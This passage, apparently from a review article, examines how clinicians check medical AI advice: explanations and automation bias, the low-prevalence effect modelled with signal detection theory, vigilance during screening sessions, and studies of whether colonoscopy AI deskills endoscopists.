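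A Korean study by Lee and colleagues, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, found a similar effect in ten people reading chest images. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers diagnosed 100 cases unaided and then again with suggestions and written rationales from one of two models. One was built on GPT-5, a year old at publication, and was right on 76% of the cases. The other used the older GPT-4o and was right on 27%. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* attributes the rise from 27% to 76% to image descriptions that experts had written for the model, so the models' ages alone don't explain the gap.

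Better rationales made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). If a reader would otherwise accept 30% of wrong suggestions, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that to 42%. Readers also made better decisions about the model's suggestions when it expressed high confidence, probably because it was more often right in those cases. High confidence would stop being a useful signal if the model were confidently wrong.

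*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict both studies. The researchers showed 101 US radiologists 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from a version of GPT-4 that can read images and predates GPT-4o. Of these three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw the model's step-by-step reasoning, and one saw five possible diagnoses with short justifications. The group that saw step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points higher than the group without AI. The team concludes that such reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

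The details support a weaker conclusion. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time. Those who saw little or no explanation did so between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the rest of the text was accurate. Seeing the reasoning therefore made radiologists neither more likely to accept wrong advice nor more likely to reject it. Part of the reasoning's advantage was that the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step, 80% of the time instead of 75%. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but the advantage was no longer significant when the team looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

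The list of five diagnoses did much worse. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, the radiologists gave it as their answer 63.3% of the time if the explanation was accurate and 80.0% if it was not. The formats were not wrong on exactly the same cases, which could explain some of the difference. The result is still surprising, because doctors draw up such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so physicians stop considering other diagnoses. If so, a list that omits the right diagnosis works much like a mammogram on which the AI has marked the wrong places and missed the tumour.

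Experienced radiologists may be better than students at judging an argument. Spitzer's radiologists averaged nearly 14 years in medicine and could compare the reasoning with the image in front of them. Khanna's students had answered only 62% of a set of practice questions correctly. On this view, an explanation mainly persuades readers to agree unless they know enough to check it. The Korean results also support this view.

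### A copilot during the consultation

In the studies discussed so far, the advice concerned a finished case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens while the doctor is still asking questions. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients in spring 2025. In 140 of these, the assistant, built on GPT-4o and a smaller version of that model, showed possible diagnoses on the screen and suggested questions to ask. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among the authors' affiliations.

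The cases were deliberately hard, and the physicians had no reference books or internet searches. They could list up to three diagnoses, and they included the correct one in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. This difference probably overstates the benefit for doctors who can look things up.

The researchers also ran the assistant in the background of the other 120 consultations, without showing its output. This provides a baseline that most of the experiments here lack: how often a physician would have made the same mistake on her own. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its error in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if its suggestions were visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) if they were hidden. So most of what looks like blind agreement may be the physician and the assistant making the same mistake independently. The adjusted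 difference was 17 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 37, so the study doesn't establish that showing the suggestions misled anyone.

An overlap this large makes sense because the assistant, like the language model in the chest-pain example, had only the information that the physician's questions brought out. A mammography AI, by contrast, receives the whole image regardless of where the radiologist looks.

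### Who is most exposed

In the Korean study, expertise in the type of image roughly halved the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54). In the example above, that would lower a reader's chance of accepting it from 30% to 19%. This agrees with the mammography experiments, where beginners followed wrong ratings most often. Readers' confidence in their own diagnosis also lowered the odds, but by less (0.80). However, the Korean readers chose from a list of possible diagnoses. In ordinary practice, an expert may find it harder to notice that a model's answer omits the right diagnosis, just as Taib's experienced readers overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked.

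Khanna's results seem to suggest the opposite. Wrong explanations did the most harm to students who were competent but suitably unsure of themselves, lowering their accuracy by 12.4 points. Overconfident students with weak knowledge gained most from explanations overall. But these results measure how much accuracy students lost, not how often they deferred. Wrong explanations lower accuracy by turning students away from the right drug, so students who would have chosen the wrong one anyway have little accuracy to lose.

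The copilot simulation shows a similar pattern. The assistant seemed to help most on the hardest cases and among the weakest physicians. On the easiest quarter of cases, accuracy was about 8 points lower with the assistant. Cusacovich and colleagues rightly treat these results as exploratory. They defined an easy case as one that physicians without the assistant had done well on, so some cases will have counted as easy by luck, and the assistant would appear to do harm on those. Some of the harm could plausibly still be real, because a doctor who already has the right answer can't improve on it by reading an argument for another one, and might be persuaded to change it.

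### Doubt and feedback

Clinicians can accept advice that they distrust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians accepted or rejected recommendations that the researchers had drafted with GPT-4, a model more than two years old at the time. Participants rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than the right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. They rejected 16% of the right ones. Perhaps a vague doubt is not enough for clinicians to reject a written diagnosis when they have no better one. Most participants were nurses, whose usual work includes assessing patients but not making every kind of diagnosis, so physicians might do better.

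These participants learned after every case whether the advice had been right, which rarely happens in a clinic. Doctors more often see whether their patients recover, which does little to protect them from being misled by wrong advice. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. A made-up AI, rather than a language model, labelled each fictitious patient as highly or less sensitive to a new drug and gave no reasons.

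Each physician saw 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, the labels did not predict how well the drug worked, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with it and 20% without it. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other group. The correct answer was 50 for both.

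The physicians' treatment choices helped to hide the error. On average, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients in the first group and 17 of the 30 in the second. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the AI was right, although the difference arose entirely because she had treated more patients in the first group. To find the error, she had to compare the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

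That cannot explain the second experiment, in which the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. About 21 of the 30 patients in each group got better, so counting recoveries would have shown that the labels were wrong. Yet the labels outweighed this evidence, even without a fluent explanation, and the physicians rated the useless drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the others. Vinas and colleagues note that the task was artificial and that the physicians probably assumed someone had validated the AI. The task was also easier than real practice in some ways, since every result arrived immediately and no other illness affected the results.

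## How does checking change as AI errors become rare, and after one is caught?

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong on a quarter of the cases or more. A product that a hospital keeps using makes far fewer mistakes, and the people who check it know that. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This can happen without boredom or carelessness. If nearly every output is correct, one that looks slightly odd is probably correct too, and a sensible reader will often let it pass.

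### The arithmetic of rare errors

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates a reader's ability to recognise errors from her willingness to object. Suppose she scores how wrong each AI output looks to her as a number, x. The scores for correct and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves, with wrong outputs scoring higher on average. The distance between the curves' centres, in standard deviations, is her discriminability, d'. With a d' of 0 she is guessing, while with a d' of 2 a typical wrong output looks more suspicious to her than about 98% of correct ones. She overrules the AI when x exceeds her decision threshold, c. Both x and c are measured from the midpoint between the two centres.

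At the midpoint, an impression is equally likely to come from a wrong output or a correct one. Above it, wrong outputs produce that impression more often than correct ones do, by a factor of e^(d'x). If a share p of all outputs is wrong, the odds that this particular one is wrong are

odds = p / (1 − p) × e^(d'x)

A reader who wants to be right as often as possible overrules the AI whenever these odds exceed 1. Solving for x gives her threshold:

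c = ln((1 − p) / p) / d'

With a d' of 2, it produces these results:

| AI outputs that are wrong | Threshold | Catch rate | Errors that escape, per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs she overrules, per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.3 | 10% | 9 | 0.5 |

Her eyesight, training and effort are the same in every row, but her catch rate falls from 84% to 10%. Patients are still safer in the bottom row than in the row above it, because the AI makes a tenth as many errors and she misses 9 instead of 54. If her catch rate had stayed at 46%, she would have missed only about 5. Care can therefore improve while her catch rate falls, but in the bottom row almost all of the safety comes from the AI.

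In the table, a missed error and a needless objection count as equally bad, which few clinicians would accept. If a miss is k times as bad, she should overrule the AI whenever k times the odds that its output is wrong exceeds 1, and the threshold becomes ln((1 − p) / kp) / d'. With 1 output in 100 wrong and k at 10, her catch rate rises from 10% to 44%, and she overrules 16 correct outputs per 1,000. With k at 99, her catch rate returns to 84%, but she overrules 157 correct outputs per 1,000 to catch 8 errors.

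Screening radiologists seem to weigh misses heavily. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) report in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* that the first readers of 1.1 million English mammogram sets wanted to recall 5.3% of the women and found cancer in 0.8%, which is between six and seven recalls for each cancer. A reader who wanted only to be right as often as possible would recall far fewer women.

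### Searching for rare targets

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed the prevalence effect in the laboratory in 2005. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, their volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. If the 7% came from a threshold at the midpoint, the formula predicts miss rates of 23% and 53% at the two lower prevalences. The volunteers adjusted in the right direction, but by less than would have been optimal.

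Many experiments have since repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (a shift of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d') hardly changed. Radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller, because the smaller studies reported more extreme results, which often means that weak results went unpublished.

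The shift was larger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because they learned from a long run of "correct, nothing there" how rare the targets were. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on spotting blast cells, immature blood cells that can indicate leukaemia. Both experts and novices became more reluctant to report them with feedback, and neither group shifted significantly without it. A radiologist rarely learns whether a film she passed as normal really was, so the effect may be weaker in hospitals than in laboratories that give constant feedback.

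The best clinical evidence comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so the share of women with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half of the women had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

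The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge, and only one radiologist read each case in the clinic. A change in threshold alone should also have cut false alarms from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic, but they fell only to 20%. With 50 healthy cases, chance could explain some of that gap. The radiologists may also have searched less in the clinic. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) concluded that rarity changes both how suspicious a spot has to look and how soon people give up on an image that seems empty.

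The size of the shift matters for oversight as much as its direction. Going from one cancer in two films to one in a hundred should have raised the Boston radiologists' threshold by about 2.6 on the formula's scale, but their error rates imply a rise of roughly 0.4. The 10% catch rate in the table therefore assumes a perfectly calculating reader, and real radiologists probably stay well above it.

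One of the mammography reading studies mentioned earlier, in which half of the women had cancer, found a larger difference. Radiologists rereading old screening mammograms without AI found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. The original screeners, who rarely saw cancer, had found 61% and cleared 98%. The rereaders had no earlier mammograms to compare with, which probably added to their false alarms but is unlikely to have helped them find more cancers.

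Raising the stakes helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more of the rare targets when finding them earned a higher reward, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward. Radiologists already have strong reasons not to miss a cancer, but the Boston group missed more cancers in real work than in an exercise.

### AI errors are rarer than the disease

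These studies concern rare cancers, but an overseer is looking for the cancers the AI missed, which are rarer still. In the screening example used earlier, 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, or 1 in 167. The AI flags 551 women, of whom 54 have cancer, about 1 in 10. It passes the other 9,449, of whom 6 have cancer, or 1 in 1,575. A radiologist who knows these rates has good reason to lower her threshold on the flagged films and raise it on the rest.

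With a d' of 2, her threshold for the unflagged films should rise by 1.13 standard deviations. If she would have found 70% of the 6 cancers the AI missed when reading alone, she should now find 27%. If the AI then improves to miss 1% of cancers instead of 10%, without raising more false alarms, she should find only 4% of the cancers it misses. The number of cancers that both miss should still drop, from 4.4 to 0.6 per 10,000 women.

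In Taib's mammography test, readers' detection of the cancers the AI missed fell from 71% to 39%. Reasonable readers could produce a drop that large by treating an unflagged film as probably normal, without having stopped thinking. Their mistake would then be trusting the AI too much, since it missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test.

Any particular kind of AI error is rarer than AI errors overall. Players of a game who searched for illegal items found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Stephen Mitroff, who studied the players, points out that any one sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than the cancer itself. Similarly, a radiologist may know that her AI misses one cancer in ten without ever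 having seen it miss the kind in the scan she is reading.

### Does attention fade during a session?

Declining vigilance can look much like the prevalence effect in a hospital's figures. The prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets are, so it is present from the start of the day and a break will not remove it. A vigilance decrement is a fall in detection as a session goes on, and rest should reverse it. In the classic evidence, from the 1940s, Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for an occasional double jump and began to miss more of them after half an hour. But as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, the observers could not look again at a jump they had missed, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

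CO-OPS, a very large British trial, tested whether fading vigilance lowers the number of cancers that readers find in breast screening (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016, *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*). Two people read every mammogram in British screening, usually in batches and in the same order, so both might be least alert for the same women. In the trial, the second person read half of the batches in the opposite order to the first. If attention fades, at least one reader should be fairly fresh for each woman in those batches.

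Having readers examine the cases in opposite orders made no difference to cancer detection. Among nearly 1.2 million women at 46 centres, the readers found cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order. This seems to be because an individual reader was as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case of a batch as in the first. However, the share of women she recalled fell from 6.4% at the start of a batch to 4.6% by the fortieth case.

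Most of those batches took less than half an hour, so the team later looked at longer sessions. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the share of cancers that readers found did not fall as they read up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. This analysis counted cancers that surfaced within three years of screening, so it would have included many that readers missed. Readers also raised fewer false alarms as the session went on, with recalls falling from 4.7% to 3.2%, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

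The team suggests that readers' threshold for recalling women rises during a session, much as it does when targets are rare. That is more plausible than an hour of reading making experts better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. At the start they recall women on such slight signs that raising the threshold a little mostly spares healthy women. In a Norwegian study of 148 radiologists, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 films, but detected cancers also fell, by 5%. Its researchers could not rule out that radiologists had put difficult cases aside for later.

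CO-OPS is good evidence that hospitals need not worry much about attention fading within an ordinary screening session. It is weaker evidence about the end of a night shift, because the readers paced themselves and took breaks when they liked. It also did not include people supervising an AI. The British readers had to judge every film themselves, whereas someone who mostly agrees with software has less to do and might lose attention more. Outside medicine, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users of AI agents stop paying close attention to the requests they approve. However, it is a position paper, and part of its evidence is people's own accounts of their work.

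Rarity and wandering attention may also be harder to separate than the definitions suggest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people who do well on vigilance tasks also find more of the rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 members of the public look for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether their thoughts had been on the task. Once the researchers accounted for those answers, the rarity of the targets often didn't improve predictions of who would miss one.

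Dewis and colleagues are right not to conclude that mind wandering explains everything. Mind wandering should make people worse at telling targets from other things, and in this experiment it increased both false alarms and misses. In the pooled experiments, however, rare targets made people more reluctant to report a target but almost no worse at recognizing one. The letter task was dull and its participants had nothing at stake, but a radiologist on her 150th normal film may be bored too. If boredom is part of her problem, breaks and variety could help with it, but they won't change the low odds of an abnormality that make her reluctant to report one.

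### After the reader catches an error

A reader who catches an error learns that the AI is less reliable than it seemed. Suppose she started with no idea how often the AI fails, and it has since been right n times in a row. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next output is wrong. If it is wrong, the estimate rises to 2/(n + 3), which is almost double, however long the good record was. It takes about n more correct outputs to bring the estimate back down. A radiologist who catches the first error after 1,000 films should therefore stay warier for about the next 1,000, which takes about ten weeks at 5,000 films a year, the minimum for British screening readers.

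When a clinician doubles her estimate of the AI's error rate, her threshold for flagging an error falls by ln(2)/d', or 0.35 if d' is 2. That would raise a catch rate of 46% to about 60%, a useful but temporary gain.

Most experiments that track people's trust through a failure have used simulated industrial plants, not clinics. In 1992, Lee and Moray had volunteers run a simulated pasteurisation plant, either by hand or with automatic controllers. The volunteers' trust fell when the plant developed a fault, then recovered gradually over later runs. This pattern roughly matches the calculation, but plant operators see a fault on their instruments within minutes, so the recovery time in the experiment can't be converted into weeks of reading mammograms.

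Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, covers much of this research, most of it from aviation and process control. In their account, people gradually learn to check less as the automation keeps succeeding, and a failure can interrupt that. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks competed for attention, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. Clinicians are therefore unlikely to learn to check properly from a few months of ordinary use, when the AI is mostly right.

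Exposing trainees to an aid's failures seems more promising. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some of them saw the aid make occasional wrong diagnoses during training. After training, the researchers recorded how much of the relevant information each person looked up before accepting the aid's advice. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked significantly more, though still not everything they should have. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to have checked least, but many who checked too little still avoided the error.

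This evidence is encouraging but limited for clinicians, because the sample was small and the trainees could test the aid's diagnosis by looking up specific readings. A language model's advice can sometimes be checked similarly, against a guideline or a test result, but a radiologist has no such quick check for a tumour that the AI has not marked.

She also notices the AI's false alarms more readily than its missed cancers. The screening AI in the example makes 497 false alarms and misses 6 cancers. She recognises most of the false alarms immediately because the mark sits on healthy tissue, but she learns of a missed cancer only if she finds it herself or someone tells her months later. So she learns to distrust the AI's marks far more than the absence of a mark. This could help explain why experienced readers in the mammography and aneurysm experiments handled false alarms well, while Taib's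 veterans overlooked so many unmarked cancers.

In theory, missed errors could also lead to more missed errors. A reader who catches one error in ten and counts only those will think the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does, raise her threshold for calling it wrong, and catch even fewer. The laboratory results suggest that this does not happen, since people shift their thresholds less when they get no feedback. Seeing targets often can also lower the threshold again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, though this also caused more false alarms. Planting errors in a clinician's worklist rests on the same idea.

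### Readers who know an AI will check them

The clinician can also read first, with the AI then looking for what she missed. This protects her first judgement from the AI's influence, but only if she searches as hard as she would alone. The formula suggests she may not. If the AI will catch 90% of what she misses, each miss does a tenth of the harm, and with a d' of 2 her best threshold rises by 1.15. A reader who used to find 84% of cancers would then find 44%.

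Together, she and the AI would miss 5.6% of the cancers, compared with 1.6% if she had kept searching as before. That is still better than the 16% she used to miss alone. But the AI is unlikely to catch 90% of the cancers she misses, because some cancers are hard for both. If she relaxes as though it will, the pair could lose much more of the benefit.

It is hard to tell from the available studies whether clinicians relax their checking. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested 231 emergency physicians in Turkey on 20 chest X-rays, half of which showed a collapsed lung. The physicians gave a first answer without the AI, then saw its marks and decided whether to order a CT scan. They recognised 54.8% of the subtle collapses on their own. In 339 readings they first called a subtle case normal, and they ordered a scan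 in 211 of these after seeing the AI's mark.

The test shows that an AI can recover many misses when it is right, as it was on every X-ray. It cannot show whether the physicians looked less carefully because an AI check would follow, since no group worked without the AI. If they did, the AI had helped to cause some of the 211 misses it recovered. The same doubt applies to the prospective screening study described at the start, in which an AI checked the mammograms that two radiologists had passed. The extra cancers it found are a clear gain only if the radiologists would also have missed them without the AI.

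Pairs of human readers offer a partial comparison. Cooper and colleagues compared second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who could not. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had wanted to recall her, the second agreed 74.7% of the time when the decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. If the first reader had passed her, the second recalled her 2.3% of the time in both cases. So a colleague's "normal" did not seem to reassure second readers the way an AI's apparently can. The screening centres chose whether to hide the decisions, so other differences between centres could have affected the result. Every reader in the programme also had a partner, so the data can't show how anyone reads without one.

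Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers supervising AI coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests, letting those tests replace part of their own checking. A fairly simple study could test whether radiologists do the same. Two groups would read the same films without AI, but only one would be told that an AI will check their work. The study would then compare how many cancers each group finds before the AI's results appear.

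## Do clinicians lose their unaided skill after months of working with AI?

To detect deskilling, researchers need a record of unaided performance over months, and colonoscopy is one of the few procedures for which clinics routinely keep one. Since 2025, three research teams have reported on endoscopists' unaided detection after clinics introduced AI. A Polish team found a sharp fall, while Japanese and Norwegian teams found none.

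### Why the detection rate matters to patients

During a colonoscopy, the endoscopist steers a camera to the far end of the colon and inspects the lining while pulling the camera back out. Her adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Removing adenomas prevents cancers, but in studies where patients had two colonoscopies in a row, endoscopists missed about 26% of adenomas the first time, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026).

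Altal and colleagues also report that each extra percentage point of ADR goes with a roughly 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing before the next examination. If that figure applied to an endoscopist whose ADR fell by six points, her patients' risk of such a cancer would rise by about a fifth (1 / 0.97⁶ = 1.20). The minimum ADR for screening is 35% in American guidelines and 25% in European ones.

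The link between adenoma detection rate (ADR) and cancer may not apply so neatly to a change in one endoscopist's rate, because it comes from comparing endoscopists with different rates. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that ADR predicts cancer because it reflects how thoroughly someone inspects the colon. CADe could weaken that link by pointing out tiny adenomas, which raise the ADR without making the inspection more thorough. This is less of a problem for unaided ADR, because no software is raising it.

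Unaided skill also matters when the AI is on. CADe can only mark what the camera shows, so if the endoscopist doesn't look behind a fold, CADe can't detect a polyp there.

### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres had joined a randomised trial of CADe and installed the software in late 2021, after which it was active on some days and not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months or so before installation with those done without AI in the three months after.

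The unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Most of the endoscopists did worse than before, and only four did better.

In the same three months, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients who had colonoscopies with AI (186 of 734). This was higher than their unaided rate at the time but, oddly, lower than their unaided rate before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which the same software raised the adenoma detection rate by about a fifth. If the endoscopists had still been as good as they were in the autumn, they should therefore have reached about 34% with it.

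The later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Dividing 25.3% by 1.2 gives 21%, close to the 22.4% that the endoscopists achieved alone, so a difference in patients could explain both figures without any loss of skill.

The mix of patients may have changed during the study, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the four centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. People who had been waiting may have been less urgent cases. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 after it, excluding the first 100 at each centre to give endoscopists time to get used to the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work could also have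 lowered detection directly, because doctors with fuller schedules have less time and get more tired.

Some of the data count against the explanation that the later patients were healthier. More of them were men (45.4% instead of 38.0%), and men have more adenomas. Adjusting for sex and for whether patients were over 60 hardly changed the result (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Healthier patients should also have had fewer advanced adenomas and cancers, but after the AI was introduced the endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy (0.063 compared with 0.062 before) and slightly more cancers (8 compared with 6). This is roughly what one would expect if they had begun to overlook small adenomas in similar patients. However, there were only about 90 advanced adenomas in total, so chance could easily hide a moderate fall. The researchers also didn't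 know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, which limits how well any adjustment can correct for differences between the groups.

If the endoscopists had become less thorough in general, that would explain the low rate with AI too, since the software can't flag anything in parts of the colon that never appear on the screen. The 25.3% could therefore reflect a change in either the patients or the endoscopists. It does not fit the simplest explanation, that AI made the endoscopists better while it was on and worse only when it was off.

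Most of the fall came from two centres. One went from 39.7% to 27.6% and another from 29.4% to 21.0%, while the two that started at about 22% fell by one and four percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain why the best centres fell the most, but not why the average fell, because the weaker centres should then have risen.

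The study has no data on withdrawal time, which is how long endoscopists spend inspecting the colon as they pull the camera back. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because withdrawal time can strongly affect the adenoma detection rate (ADR). She also expects that some differences between the patients remained after the adjustment.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that most randomised trials of CADe may overestimate how much AI raises ADR. Endoscopists in the comparison group may also use AI on other patients, which could lower their unaided ADR. In Poland, a comparison within the same three months would show AI raising ADR by about three points, although the rates with and without AI were both below the original one.

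A much larger American study avoids this problem by using a baseline from before the AI was introduced. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that 42 Veterans Health Administration facilities that received CADe raised their ADR from 50.7% to 54.9%, while 97 facilities without it went from 51.8% to 51.1%. The study did not measure unaided skill, but it suggests that the lower ADR seen in Poland after AI was installed is not the usual outcome. It also had control facilities, which the Polish comparison lacked.

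### No fall in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre had CADe in half of its rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with CADe to 2,356 examined without it. They excluded patients examined by novices and split the remaining endoscopists into high and low detectors, according to whether their ADR had been at least 25% before CADe.

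The team tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that makes gradual changes visible. In a typical version with a reference rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 30% of her patients gains 5 points per 100 colonoscopies, and one whose rate falls to 20% loses 5. In the rooms without CADe, high detectors maintained a high ADR and low detectors showed no significant change.

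An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called this the first robust evidence that long-term CADe use does not deskill endoscopists. It also noted that some of the researchers had helped to develop CADe systems. (It describes the Polish fall as greatest among less experienced endoscopists, which is wrong, since everyone in that study was experienced.)

Henry and East noticed, however, that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers in the patients examined without CADe and only 16 in those examined with it. They think CADe may have distracted endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team answers that these cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so an endoscopist would hardly need CADe to see them. The team adds that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching did not capture.

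The reply is plausible, but it weakens the evidence against deskilling. If the patients in the rooms without CADe had more disease, the endoscopists' unaided ADR would look better than it should. That difference alone could hide a steady decline over three years only if it also grew. But ordinary improvement with practice could hide a decline, because the study had no group of endoscopists who never used AI. The team now says that the studies of deskilling differ too much to allow a definite conclusion.

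Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before, during and after a period with CADe. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Together they performed 5,013 colonoscopies during the study. Instead of ADR, the researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm the type of polyp.

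The experienced endoscopists found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before they had the AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after losing it. None of these differences was statistically significant. Three of the six endoscopists did better after losing the AI than before they had it, and three did worse.

The less experienced group's rate was 31.9% before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. Most of the increase from the first phase to the last can be explained by a change in who did the colonoscopies. The endoscopists with the lowest rates did few in the last phase, one of them only 14, so the group's rate would have risen to 35.8% even if each of the seven had kept the same rate as at the start. Using a model that accounts for who did each colonoscopy, Pedersen and colleagues found practically no change (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

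### How far the results conflict

| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Japan (Okumura and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19, all experienced | No novices | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies | 1,443 without AI | 4,712, half without AI | 5,013 in three phases |
| What counts as a find | Adenoma or cancer | Adenoma | Polyp of 5 mm or more |
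| AI during the unaided period | In use on other days | In use in other rooms | Removed |
| Time covered | 3 months before and 3 after | 3 years | Several months in each phase |
| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2% |

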